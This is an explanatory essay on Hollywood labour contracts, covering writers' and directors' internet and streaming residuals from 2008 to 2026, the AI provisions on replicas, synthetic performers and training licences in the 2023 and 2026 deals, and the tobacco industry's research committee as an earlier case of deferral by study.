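| Streaming for the next year | 0.24% | 3% of a set minimum payment for each half-year; in the contract's third year, 2% of a fixed sum for network prime time |
| Later streaming of television programmes | 0.24% | 2% |
| Streaming of films with advertising | Nothing | 1.2% |
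| Permanent downloads | 0.3%, then 0.36% | 0.36%, then 0.7% for television and 0.65% for films |
| Download rentals | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Work made for the internet | Only drama derived from programmes already under the contract | Everything except low-budget work by non-professional writers |
| Access to the studios' internet contracts | None | Quarterly inspection, without deletions |

This is the union's account of its own strike, and it makes the result on downloads look better than it was. The chart gives only the new rates of 0.65% and 0.7%, and omits that they applied only after the first 50,000 copies of a film or 100,000 of a television programme. If a film sold 200,000 downloads and the studio received $10 for each, the writers would get $11,550 under the February terms, compared with $6,000 under the November offer and $50,000 under their original demand. If it sold only 40,000, they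 would get just $240 more under the February terms than under the offer.

Payment for streaming improved by more. For an hour-long network drama, the studio owed $654 for each half-year in the contract's first year. In the third year the payment became 2% of the distributor's gross, but the contract fixed that gross at $40,000 per half-year, so the writers would get $800 however much the studio earned. On the same $40,000, the November offer would have paid $96.

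Handel thought the fixed sum removed most of the percentage's apparent benefit, though the arrangement might help the writers argue for a real percentage in 2011. They may have given up a little money for it, because most other programmes moved to 3.5% of the minimum in the third year, and that rate would have paid roughly $815 for an hour-long network drama. He was also unhappy with the free window, because people who have missed an episode are unlikely to wait weeks to catch up.

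He expected internet payments to be so small for the next few years that auditing them individually would usually cost more than it recovered. If he was right, accepting the study would have cost the writers little in residuals before 2010. They lost 100 days of work in the strike, and tens of thousands of other people lost their jobs, according to Apted and Cates (2007) in *Negotiations Announcement*. The stronger reason for refusing the study was that the November offer would have let a studio make an original internet series without applying the writers' contract to it. A union that has no contract for a kind of work has little to build on in the next negotiation.

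### The directors' own study

The Directors Guild of America had meanwhile commissioned its own study of the same market. In the spring of 2006, its leaders spent a weekend listening to half a dozen outside experts. They then hired consultants to produce "unbiased forecasts" of new media, which the guild combined into one report for its board and negotiators, as its adviser Ken Ziffren recalled in DGA's *Ken Ziffren*. The research took more than a year and cost nearly $2 million, according to Los Angeles Times' *Writers have a lot riding on a director*. The guild rehired one of the consultants, Tom Wolzien, in 2009 to update the forecasts before the next talks, as DGA (2009) announced. Digital Media Law (2009), an industry blog, wrote that the guild had never publicly identified the other firm.

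The directors shared their findings with the writers' leaders in December 2007. *Guilds Will Meet to Discuss New Media* (DGA, 2007) said that neither union would comment on the meeting, but people familiar with the research told the Los Angeles Times that it supported the studios' view that internet business was still in its formative stage. The writers responded with their own findings, which showed rapid growth. When the directors' members approved their contract, the guild said that new media was "still years away" from being the industry's main source of revenue, according to World Screen's *DGA Members Ratify New Contract with the AMPTP*. Ziffren, who had commented on the research throughout, personally expected the internet to take business from existing markets in the short run and did not think that downloads and streaming would overtake film discs.

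The directors largely agreed with the studios about the market, but they still did not wait. They had postponed their own talks for two months out of respect for the writers. Formal bargaining began on 12 January 2008 and ended five days later. In the announcement by DGA (2008), Gil Cates, who led the bargaining, said the guild wanted to lay "the groundwork for a future whose outlines are not yet clear". Because revenue was uncertain, the directors concentrated on coverage of work made for the internet and on information, both of which would be useful under almost any forecast.

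Under the contract, the guild could inspect the studios' internet agreements every quarter, including confidential ones, and the first inspection reached back to January 2006. The studios also had to supply data on request, such as the number of downloads and streams and the price of advertising. A three-year study would have needed to collect much of this information. The directors got an enforceable right to it and were paid while they collected it. Ziffren thought that 2008 was no "watershed moment" and that access to information mattered more for now. He hoped the actors' unions would come to agree.

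The directors' deal became the model for the writers'. Ziffren and a colleague had settled nearly all the wording on the distributor's gross and access to records before formal talks began. On the Friday after the deal, they went through five pages of that wording line by line with the writers' lawyers, and both unions signed the same language after minor changes. The AMPTP companies called the directors' agreement "an important precedent" in a statement quoted in Next TV's *Directors, Studios Reach New Contract*.

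This makes it hard to say what the strike achieved. Most of the improvements in the writers' chart were already in the directors' contract, and the directors did not strike. But the studios badly wanted the writers' strike to end, and some people at the time thought this gave the directors more leverage. The directors credited their own preparation. Both explanations are plausible and fit the order of events.

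### Terms that expired

The directors' internet terms had both a sunset clause and a review clause. Under the sunset clause, the provisions on downloads, streaming with advertising and excerpts would expire with the 2008 contract and be "of no force and effect thereafter". The home video formula had never had such a deadline. The review clause required the parties to meet at least 60 days before the expiry to negotiate replacements based on conditions at the time. For downloads, they agreed to consider, among other evidence, whether downloads were displacing disc sales and how wholesale prices had changed.

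The sunset clause did not cover the older 1.2% for rentals, which stayed in force. Under DGA's *Sideletter No. 35* (2008), which deals with work made for the internet, the residuals expired but the guild's coverage of the work continued. The same agreement acknowledged that the economics of such work were "presently uncertain" and that future contracts should reflect any viable business that developed. The studios had cited this uncertainty in July 2007 as a reason to postpone terms, and six months later they accepted it as a reason to make the terms temporary.

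The expiry date was a risk for the directors as well as the studios. If the terms had lapsed without a replacement, the directors might have had no streaming residual. The studios also reserved the right to argue later that the internet had become part of the main market and that they should owe nothing extra for it, much as Meyer had argued in 2007.

Neither the writers' summary of their internet terms nor Handel's analysis mentions a sunset clause for writers, though their whole contract expired on 1 May 2011. The terms covered only the internet, mobile devices and other platforms known on 13 February 2008, so a new kind of platform would need a new negotiation instead of automatically inheriting an old rate. The directors' definition of a cassette, by contrast, had included devices not yet invented.

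Both settlements left some questions for later. The writers and studios set up a committee on the reuse of programmes on new digital broadcast channels. They also agreed to hold company-by-company meetings about sending residuals data electronically, which the studios had first said they intended to do more than ten years earlier. The directors agreed to a small-scale deferral by study, with a committee on excerpts shown online. They promised to file no claims about the excerpts for the first six months, on condition that the studios paid whatever was not in dispute, which gave the directors some protection while they waited.

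The directors and studios revised their internet terms in July 2011, according to the heading of DGA's *Sideletter No. 15* (2011), but the download rates for films continued past the expiry date. WGA East's *Residuals Survival Guide* still lists writers' rates as 20% of 1.8% on the first 50,000 copies and 20% of 3.25% after that, or 0.36% and 0.65%, the same as in 2008. The directors had announced in January 2008 that download residuals would be based on the distributor's gross instead of the producer's gross, but the formula still includes the old 20%.

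## How the 2008 internet terms fared as streaming grew

In 2008 the unions and studios agreed on prices for downloads and ad-supported streaming. Within five years, growth had shifted to original series with full television budgets on monthly subscription services, such as Netflix's *House of Cards* and *Orange Is the New Black*, both released in 2013. The 2008 terms are therefore a good test of lock-in, where a term outlasts the conditions that justified it because it has become hard to change. The home video formula, by comparison, has barely changed since the mid-1980s. The unions won higher payments for subscription streaming in 2014, 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2026, but they needed much longer to change what those payments depended on.

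### A hit under the early terms

The cast of *Orange Is the New Black* worked under a new media agreement that the Screen Actors Guild first reached in 2009, when television made for the internet was mostly clips of under five minutes. According to Portside's *“Orange Is the New Black” Signalled the Rot Inside the Streaming Economy*, a reprint of a New Yorker article, residuals began only after an episode had been on Netflix for 52 weeks. They were a percentage of the licence fee that Netflix paid the producer, Lionsgate, so they did not depend on audience size. Emma Myles, who appeared in six seasons, received about $20 in residuals for the series in the first half of 2023. She still received around $600 a year for a handful of guest appearances on *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit*, going back to 2004.

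A better-known figure from the same show, $27.30, is misleading. It comes from a statement Kimiko Glenn posted on TikTok, which Fortune (2023) called a residual but the New Yorker article describes as her share of overseas levies. The new-media agreement was also only one reason for the low pay. The cast was large and mostly unknown, and the show began as an experiment on a tight budget. Residuals were higher while Lionsgate could resell the series to foreign cable channels, but dried up as Netflix expanded abroad.

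### Revising the price

In 2014 the writers negotiated minimum pay for high-budget subscription series, along with a new residual that followed the directors' formula. WGA's *High-Budget SVOD Residuals under the 2014 MBA* explains the residual (SVOD is subscription video on demand, and the MBA is the writers' contract). The writer's initial fee covered the first year on the service, worldwide. For each of the next two years, a service with at least 15 million subscribers owed 30% of a base amount, and a smaller service owed 65% as much. For a one-hour episode, the base for a writer credited with both story and script reached $24,558. At that base, the writer earned $14,735 in residuals (2 × 30% × $24,558) for three years on Netflix.

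In December 2016 the directors agreed to a formula that, they said, more than tripled the residual on the largest services. DGA (2016) put the three-year residual at $50,000, up from less than $15,000. The writers adopted the same formula in 2017, but WGA East's *Summary of the 2017 MBA* describes an increase of 50%. Both figures are accurate, because the 50% reflects only a new multiplier for services with more than 45 million domestic subscribers. Cutting the unpaid period from a year to 90 days raised the three-year total by another 58%, a first payment for use abroad added 35%, and a higher base added 4.5%. Together, the four changes multiplied the total by 3.35. For services with under a million subscribers, the multiplier fell from 65% to 20%, because the directors wanted to leave new entrants room to grow.

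The 2020 contracts raised residuals by a further 46%, through a higher base and larger percentages in the first three years. The directors again settled first. DGA (2020) said that the new residual exceeded what the most popular network series earned on average from all markets. The writers did not strike in 2014, 2017 or 2020.

| Writers' contract | Payment for use abroad | Three-year residual, one-hour episode, largest service |
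|---|---|---|
| 2014 | None | $14,735 |
| 2017 | 35% of the domestic payment, declining after the third year | $49,369 |
| 2020 | 35% of the domestic payment, permanently | $72,067 |
| 2023 | Depends on the number of foreign subscribers | $87,546 |
| 2026, first year | As in 2023, about 6% higher on the largest services | $89,370 |

The first figure covers an episode's first three years on the service, including the unpaid one. The others cover three paid years.

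Each new price applied mainly to new series. A series licensed under an earlier contract kept its old terms, even for seasons not yet written, a practice known as grandfathering. WGA East's *2020 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2020) explains that the 2020 contract ended this for most series from July 2021, but not for those licensed under the 2014 contract. An episode written in 2022 for a Netflix drama that began in 2016 could therefore earn $14,735 over three years, while an equivalent episode of a new series earned $72,067.

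The 1.2% of the licence fee that writers won for online rentals in 2001 has not changed. The same rate applies to films that studios license to subscription services, and the screenwriter John August was still receiving it two decades later. In *Feature Residuals and the Mystery of SVOD*, August (2021) explained that a percentage works well when two independent companies agree on the fee. But Disney owns both *Aladdin*, which he co-wrote, and the service that shows it, so the contract requires Disney to estimate a fee from comparable films. Rentals and subscription streaming still earned the film's two writers $712,104 in the first 15 months after its cinema release, more than three times what they got from home video.

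### Why the payment does not follow viewing

A fixed streaming residual is the product of three numbers, which WGA East's *High-Budget SVOD Residuals* lists:

residual = base × subscriber factor × exhibition-year percentage

The base depends on the length of the programme and the writer's credit. The subscriber factor ranges from 20% for services with under a million domestic subscribers to 150% for those with more than 45 million. The last number falls as the programme ages, so most of the money comes early. Under the 2020 contract it was 45% in the first paid year, 20% in the fifth and 1.5% from the thirteenth onward. AMPTP (2023) calculated that an episode on Netflix or Amazon paid $72,000 over three years, $99,000 over five and $114,000 over seven.

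None of the three numbers depends on how many people watch. Two one-hour episodes written in the same year for the same service earn the same amount, even if one has fifty times the audience. The subscriber factor also stays at the level it had when the programme was written, so writers earn no more from old work when the service grows.

Television residuals were often fixed sums too, but a network owed one for every rerun, and a popular show could be rerun many times and then sold to local stations. A streaming original usually stays on one service, where it is always available, so it has no reruns. Its success helps the writer only indirectly, for instance if the service orders another season.

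### Three more years of study

In 2020, the writers' union proposed a bonus that would rise in steps with the number of streams (WGA East, *MBA Negotiations 2020*, 2020). It didn't get the bonus, and when it asked again in 2023, the studios refused to make a counter-offer. The writers went on strike that May.

By 11 August 2023, 102 days into the strike, the studios had shifted to proposing a study instead of a viewing-based residual. They would let six members of the union's staff examine limited viewing data for three years, and the writers could ask for the residual again in 2026, according to WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023). The existing residual would apply in the meantime. The union's account mentions no duty to act on the findings.

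This offer was harder to justify than the one in 2007, when nobody knew how large internet revenue would be. In 2023 the companies already had viewing figures that the union lacked. Netflix had waited until the final season of *Orange Is the New Black* to tell the show's producers that 100 million users had seen at least one episode. Tara Herrmann, an executive producer, said the number made her feel "like I want to renegotiate my contract."

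How much a popular show is worth to a streaming service was still worth studying. Sanson (2025), in *Disrupted Paydays*, a peer-reviewed article on Hollywood pay, argues that popularity is only loosely related to financial value on a subscription service, because subscribers pay for the whole library. A modest show that stops people from cancelling could be worth more than a hit they would have stayed for anyway. This is a serious objection to paying by views, but it concerns what the companies should reward, and six people examining viewing totals could not have settled that.

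The writers rejected the offer and reached a deal in late September, after a 148-day strike. According to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, a series or film earns a bonus of 50% of its fixed residual if its views in its first 90 days, or in the first 90 days of any later year, equal at least 20% of the service's domestic subscribers. The number of views is the hours that domestic subscribers streamed divided by the running time. On a service with 60 million domestic subscribers, an eight-hour season would need 12 million views, or 96 million hours streamed.

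The bonus for a one-hour episode on one of the largest services starts from a base of $30,398, the 2020 figure plus 2.5%.

- Domestic residual for the first year: $30,398 × 150% × 45% = $20,519
- Foreign residual for the first year: $30,398 × 90% × 45% = $12,311
- Total without the bonus: $32,830
- Bonus: 50% × $32,830 = $16,415
- Total with the bonus: $49,245

The writers had wanted a bonus scale with several steps, but their bonus has only one. The residual for an episode is $32,830 if its season reaches 19% of subscribers, and $49,245 whether it reaches 20% or 80%. Actors get a larger bonus, 75% of the residual. In a SAG-AFTRA example, a guest star in a half-hour episode earns $3,462 for the first year without the bonus and $6,059 with it.

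The studios gave up much less on access to data. They agreed to report the hours streamed for the programmes they make for their own services, but the union must keep the figures confidential and can share them with members only in aggregate. As The Ankler pointed out, writers still can't learn how many people watched their own show. The August offer included much the same restriction.

The strike's effect on foreign residuals is harder to judge. In May the studios had offered a foreign factor of 60% for the largest services, and the writers had asked for 150%. The final figure was 90%. The resulting rise of 76% over three years first appeared in the directors' settlement, reported by Next TV in *Directors Guild Reaches Deal With Producers, Ups Int’l Streaming Residuals by 76%*. The directors did not strike, but they negotiated during the writers' strike.

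If the writers had accepted the study, they could not have won a bonus before the 2026 contract. Instead, they used the 2026 talks to increase the bonus they already had. According to the latest WGA summary, it will rise from 50% to 75% for programmes released after 1 January 2027. At the 2023 rates, the bonus in the example above would then be $24,623.

### A foothold or a low base

Both unions credit the 2008 terms with making these gains possible. *Today in Guild History*, an article in the writers' union's magazine, *Written By*, describes the coverage of internet work won that year as the groundwork for the streaming terms of 2014, 2017 and 2020. Thomas Schlamme, who co-chaired the directors' negotiations in 2016, gave thanks for "the flag that the DGA planted in 2008".

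The unions have a good case that the 2008 coverage mattered. The studios' narrow offer on the eve of the 2007 strike would have left out *Orange Is the New Black*, because Jenji Kohan based it on a memoir rather than an existing programme. The writers would then have had to argue for both coverage and pay with companies that were used to neither union coverage nor union rates. But a service that wanted established television writers might have accepted the union's terms anyway, so the 2008 coverage may have mattered less than the unions believe.

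Coverage and price also fared differently because the parties had treated them differently. The directors' 2008 residuals for work made for the internet expired with the contract, while their coverage of that work continued. The studios could try out a price without committing to it for decades, and the directors could negotiate a higher one without first proving their right to bargain over the work.

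The less favourable reading is that the early terms set such a low base that each later increase looked large. Schlamme did not really dispute that the early rates were low, but he praised the directors for setting conditions that let the medium "experiment and flourish". For people who worked on the first hits, though, those experimental terms lasted for the show's whole run. The writers' union still described the residuals under the 2017 and 2020 contracts as "far too low" for services with a worldwide audience.

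The three-year residual started low but grew almost sixfold between the 2014 and 2023 contracts. The directors' settlements raised the amounts without a strike, and pattern bargaining passed the increases on to the other unions. But it also passed on the payment formula, which stayed locked in and did not account for viewing. Even the bonus that the writers won in 2023 is a percentage of the fixed residual.

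### What writers and actors have earned

Sanson found that writers' total residuals rose by 48% between 2011 and 2021, to $493.6 million, with streaming accounting for 45% of the total. Streaming income more than made up for losses elsewhere, including a 71% fall in home video. This is evidence against the idea that the early terms ruined writers. But the figures come from the writers' union, and they don't show how much a typical episode earned or how evenly writers shared the money. Some of the growth came from an increase in the number of series, and some from old programmes that studios licensed to streaming services.

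That second source has since weakened. Writers' streaming residuals fell for the first time in 2025, to $330.7 million from $346.6 million the year before, according to a union report that Variety covered and the Russian trade site Фильм Про summarised in *Конец потокового Клондайка*. Residuals for programmes made for streaming, whose rates the unions kept renegotiating, continued to rise.

Few people have received the viewing bonus so far. Written By's *Streaming Bonus Gain Comes to Top-Viewed Shows* lists 25 series and two films that have earned it, including *Bridgerton*, *Fallout* and *Severance*. About 4% of streaming output qualifies, and fewer than 30 Netflix titles did in 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit*. If 30 one-hour, ten-episode series had qualified, the first-year bonuses would have totaled about $5 million, or 1.5% of what writers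 received from streaming that year.

Actors had expected more from their streaming bonus, which Fortune reported in 2023 would be worth about $40 million a year. Фильм Про, citing Deadline, reported in *Менее 1% членов SAG-AFTRA получат бонусы за успехи стриминговых проектов* that in October 2026 the actors' union was preparing to distribute about $1.5 million from its streaming bonus fund to some 700 performers for programmes released in 2024. That is roughly $2,100 each, and the recipients make up 0.4% of the union's members. The sum may leave out bonuses that the studios paid directly to the casts of successful shows, so the full amount is probably higher.

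## AI in Hollywood contracts, 2023 to 2026

When the writers' contract ran out on 1 May 2023, ChatGPT had been public for five months. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) wanted to limit generative AI, software that learns from existing material and produces new text, images or sound. It proposed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that studios could not treat AI output as source material (the book or other work behind a script), and that nobody could train AI on scripts written under the union's contract. The WGA's chart of the talks shows that the studios offered only annual meetings on technology, with no end date, unlike the three-year study they had proposed in 2007.

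AMPTP (2023) gave the studios' reasons on 4 May. It said that AI raised hard creative and legal questions, and that writers wanted to use it without changing how the industry determines credits, which was "complicated given AI material can't be copyrighted". The subject therefore needed "a lot more discussion". AMPTP added that writers already had some protection, because their contract excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of scripts from its definition of a writer, so AI could not receive a writing credit.

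The copyright problem was mainly a reason for studios to be careful about using AI, since a studio that doesn't own part of a script may be unable to stop others from copying it. It did not prevent anyone from agreeing on what to pay a person who rewrites an AI draft.

### From annual meetings to binding terms

The studios accepted AI terms from the directors in June 2023, about a month after telling the writers that the subject needed more discussion. The directors' contract barred studios from delegating members' work to generative AI. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* calls it the first AI deal that any union negotiated.

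On 11 August the studios made the writers a much more detailed offer, which AMPTP (2023) published later that month. If a studio gave a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite, it would pay the full screenplay fee instead of the lower rewrite fee. The AI draft would not count as source material in deciding credits, and the writer would not lose "separated rights", which let the writer of an original story keep certain uses of it, such as publishing it as a book. Studios would have to tell writers when text they gave them was AI-generated, and could not require writers to use AI. The offer contained nothing on training.

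AMPTP did not attribute this change to anything it had learned since May. Most of the new terms relied on distinctions already in the contract, such as the one between a screenplay and a rewrite, so the studios could probably have written them in the spring. By August, the writers had been on strike for more than three months. Discussion helped with the details, but it took only days. The union sent a revised AI proposal on 16 August, and the studios answered the next day with changes that addressed the writers' concerns. AMPTP then described the two sides as close on AI.

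The contract that ended the strike in September kept the main points of the August offer, as Written By describes them. The writers gave up their demand to keep AI out of writing altogether. A studio could generate a draft with AI, but it couldn't pay a writer less for working on it. The studios had first offered meetings instead of rules. The contract included both, requiring each company to meet the union at least twice a year, if the union asked, to discuss its use of AI.

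The writers won only a reservation of rights on AI training. They could still argue that their contract or other law prohibits studios from training AI on their scripts, which the law firm DLA Piper (2023) summarised as the ability to challenge the practice. The reservation gives writers no payment and places no obligation on studios, but it means a studio cannot later claim that the union gave up the argument by signing.

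### What the actors got in 2023

The actors also went on strike that summer and settled in November. Their strongest AI terms covered digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, a studio that scanned an actor for one film needed the actor's consent to use the replica in another, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the use. It also had to pay at least the minimum rate for a day's work. An arbitrator could award money for a violation but could not order a studio to remove the replica from a film.

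The consent requirement gave less protection to actors with little bargaining power. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in answers to members' questions that a studio could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a scan. The union said studios had already been doing this less openly, and that actors would now at least know in advance.

The contract was much looser on "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures that look like real people but are not recognisable as any particular person. If a studio used one in a role that an actor would otherwise have played, it had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The phrase "if any" allowed the bargaining to end with no compensation.

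The contract left payment for training to regular meetings, again with the words "if any". SAG-AFTRA told members that the courts were considering whether training requires consent, that the US Copyright Office was studying the subject, and that the union could return to it depending on what they decided. The union therefore also had a reason to wait for research that neither side controlled. SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the right to object to training, though the contract did not mention it. The contract's review clause required the parties to start renegotiating the generative AI section six months before it expired.

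### The four-year contracts of 2026

The writers' next contract runs until 1 May 2030. It keeps the AI terms of 2023 and adds one about training (WGA, 2026). A studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts to train generative AI. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

The duty to notify the union applies only if the studio receives payment, the buyer is outside its corporate group, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio could therefore train an internal model on its own scripts, or license them to a sister company, without notifying the union. The clause also does not cover AI companies that train on scripts without a licence. Because it sets no deadline, a studio could apparently sign a deal first and notify the union afterwards. The union kept its right under federal labour law to request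 information it needs to enforce the AI rules, which may reveal some of these uses.

The studios refused to share revenue from AI licences. According to TheWrap's report on the directors' contract, they argued that they hadn't yet worked out how to make money from licensing their films and characters to AI companies, and did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. Disney had planned a venture with OpenAI, but it collapsed earlier in 2026 after OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The studios therefore had little revenue to share, but Disney had come close enough to a deal to show that such revenue was a realistic prospect.

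AI training also had to compete with the WGA's health fund, a more urgent problem that the union described as a key focus of the talks. The companies agreed to put $280 million of new money into the fund. The directors had faced a similar choice in 2004, when they put their own health plan ahead of DVD residuals.

The actors, whose contract lasts until 30 June 2030, got the same notice and discussion when a studio licenses their performances for training. They made more progress on synthetic performers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value over both a live actor and a digital replica. They also committed to a schedule for notice and bargaining,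 and the union can take a violation to arbitration and seek more than the actor would have earned.

The comparison with replicas could exclude many uses. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that if a studio said a stunt was too dangerous for any human, for example, the union would ask why a replica of an actor couldn't do it, since the two technologies have much the same capabilities. Actors have a right to consent to their replicas and be paid for them. But the parties did not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

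Before the talks, observers expected the union to demand a fixed fee, known as the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. A studio using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union member would have earned for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was a nonstarter because such uses were still hypothetical.

Uncertainty is a better reason for postponing a price for AI training than for refusing a fee for synthetic performers. A model may learn from thousands of scripts, and it is hard to tell what each one contributed. The proposed fee for a synthetic performer had an obvious basis in the wages of the actor who didn't get the job. The studios accepted a similar basis for replicas made independently of a production, such as one that an actor creates to license out. Pay for those replicas had been freely negotiable since 2023, but the new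 contract sets the day rate as a minimum and adds residuals.

DGA (2026) announced that the directors had renewed their 2023 terms, which require that a person continue to do directors' work, and had gained control over AI-generated footage made for their projects. When negotiating to hire a director, studios must say whether and how they plan to use AI. Employers will also pay for a training programme. The Miami Herald reported that the directors' union will also receive notice when a studio licenses a director's work to train generative AI.

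### From talks to a fixed price

The table ranks these terms by how much a union can enforce if a studio does no more than it has to.

| Type of term | Examples | What the union can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Talks only | Annual meetings offered in May 2023; the actors' 2023 talks on pay for training | A meeting |
| Notice | Training licences, 2026 | Written disclosure, then a discussion on request |
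| Duty to bargain | Synthetic performers, 2023 | Good-faith negotiation, with no guarantee of a deal |
| Arbitration against a standard | Synthetic performers, 2026 | A ruling on whether the use met the standard, and damages |
| Fixed price | Day rate for reusing a replica; full fee for working from an AI draft | Payment of a known minimum |

Notice matters because a union can't object to a licence it doesn't know about, but the right is modest. A studio satisfies the clause by disclosing the licence and attending a meeting, even if it offers no money.

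A duty to bargain goes further, because a studio that negotiates in bad faith breaks it. The actors could already take such a claim to arbitration under the 2023 contract. But that contract had no test of whether using a synthetic performer was justified, so a studio that negotiated in good faith and ended up paying nothing would probably have complied. The 2026 standard gives the arbitrator such a test.

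How well arbitration deters a studio depends on the studio's chance of losing and the likely damages. Suppose hiring an actor would cost $20,000 and generating a synthetic performer costs almost nothing. A fixed fee of $20,000 would eliminate the saving. With arbitration, if the union has a 40% chance of winning and damages equal the actor's pay, the studio's expected cost is 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000, so it still saves $12,000. Damages would have to reach $50,000 to deter the studio as much as the fee would. The actors therefore gained a lot from the provision that damages can exceed an actor's pay.

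Legal costs and delay add to the deterrent. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around bookings for stages, locations and crew. He also argued that the vague standard helps the union, because a company can't be sure how an arbitrator will read it, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". This is plausible while the clause is untested, but a first ruling that accepted a weak justification could resolve much of the uncertainty in the studios' favour.

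### Flexible terms or a postponed price

Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the actors' terms let the two sides work out the rules on real projects as the technology develops, and make them more concrete in the next contract if necessary. A fixed fee could also have turned out badly for actors. It would have let studios use synthetic performers simply by paying, and a fee based on an ordinary actor's wages might look very low if a synthetic performer became a star. The home video formula had applied a rate designed for cassettes to discs that cost far less to make. An arbitrator applying a general standard can take such changes into account.

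If the use of synthetic performers is hypothetical, as the studios claim, that is also a reason to agree on a fee now, because a studio with no plans to use them would pay nothing. In 1973 the studios made a similar agreement when they gave writers a percentage of cassette revenue while there was hardly any to share. They may have refused this time because they want to keep open the option of using synthetic performers, or because they feared that other unions would demand something similar. The lack of a workable formula is a less convincing explanation, since TheWrap's article refers to a "Tilly Tax" for commercials.

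The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the writers' summary light on AI and predicted that the issue would get harder over the contract's four years, a long time at the current pace of AI progress. The delay is likely to hurt the writers more than the actors. By default, studios now have to justify each use of a synthetic performer, but they own the copyright in scripts and can keep all the income from licensing them for AI training unless they agree to share it. Even if the writers win a share of that income in 2030, it may not cover licences that studios have already sold, since new terms in Hollywood often apply only to later work.

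So far there is little sign that the wait has done anyone much harm. After meeting every major studio under the 2023 contract, the writers' union had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI drafts, according to Written By. No dispute over the 2026 clauses appears to have become public by early December 2026. The actors' union has meanwhile extended the approach to television animation through a separate deal. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) describes that deal as expanding AI protections, and members ratified it in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

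The lack of public disputes is weak evidence that the clauses are working, or that nobody has needed them. The actors' main contract had been in force for only five months, and films take longer than that to make. Confidentiality agreements also cover discussions of training licences, so a studio could have sold a licence and met the unions about it without the public finding out.

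## Tobacco companies and the promise of research

In January 1954 the largest American tobacco companies promised to pay for research into whether smoking was harmful. The body they created lasted 45 years, whereas the Hollywood studios asked for three years in 2007. Lawsuits and leaks later exposed the tobacco companies' private papers, so researchers can compare what the companies said in public with what they knew.

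The historian Allan Brandt (2007) writes in *The Cigarette Century* that lung cancer was almost unknown in 1900 and that its steep rise followed that of the cigarette. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939. An article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By the end of 1953, experiments on mice had put the subject in the newspapers.

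### The Frank Statement

That December, the companies' chief executives met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes. John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it.

Accounts differ on why the tobacco companies funded research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry* describes a plan to sow doubt. Brandt, who testified for the US government when it later sued the companies, agreed under cross-examination that they had decided in December 1953 "to do good science, independent science". The companies quoted this answer in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005). Both accounts could be right, since good science can take a long time and the companies could cite unfinished research as a reason to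 wait.

"A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" ran as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million people. An industry archive holds the text under the title *TIRC Announced*. The companies acknowledged that "doctors of professional standing" had carried out the mouse experiments, but wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were not harmful and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of national repute would run the research, advised by a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

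The companies issued the Frank Statement more to calm their customers than to head off a particular rule, so it was not at first deferral by study in the strict sense. It came to work that way in the 1960s, when regulators and Congress considered health warnings. The companies set no deadline for the research and did not promise to act if the findings were bad. They sold cigarettes without a federal health warning for twelve years after the statement.

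### Who chose the projects

Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building. In 1954 the committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a research foundation the sugar industry set up in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

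The advisory board of outside scientists decided which grant applications to fund. Brandt agreed in court that the board "always made the judgment about what to fund and what not to fund." By the companies' figures, the council spent more than $300 million between 1954 and 1999 on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. That averages less than $7 million a year, or about $225,000 a grant. In 1989, R.J. Reynolds spent more than $1.6 million on a single neon sign of its cartoon camel in Times Square, enough to pay for about seven average grants.

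The two sides in the lawsuit disagreed about how much of this work addressed whether smoking causes cancer, the question raised in the Frank Statement. The government argued that the companies had failed to fund independent research on it. The companies pointed to animal experiments and to papers in which the council's grantees linked smoking to disease. Brandt conceded that the council and the companies' laboratories had together eventually covered every area of the subject, though with "different emphases". But Sheldon Sommers, the council's scientific director from 1981 to 1987, testified in 1986 that relevance to smoking and health was not the main factor in rating applications, and that scientific merit counted at least as much. If so, the council could have funded a lot of sound biology that did little to answer the question.

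Lawyers also had a say in what the council funded. In 1978 its legal counsel advised against funding a study of how nicotine affects the central nervous system. Sommers, then a member of the board, protested in a letter that the council should in that case become the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research, CLIPT for short". The council funded the project two months later. Philip Morris USA and the other defendants cited the letter as proof that the board was independent. The episode is reasonable evidence that the board could win such an argument, but also that lawyers were screening research for legal risk.

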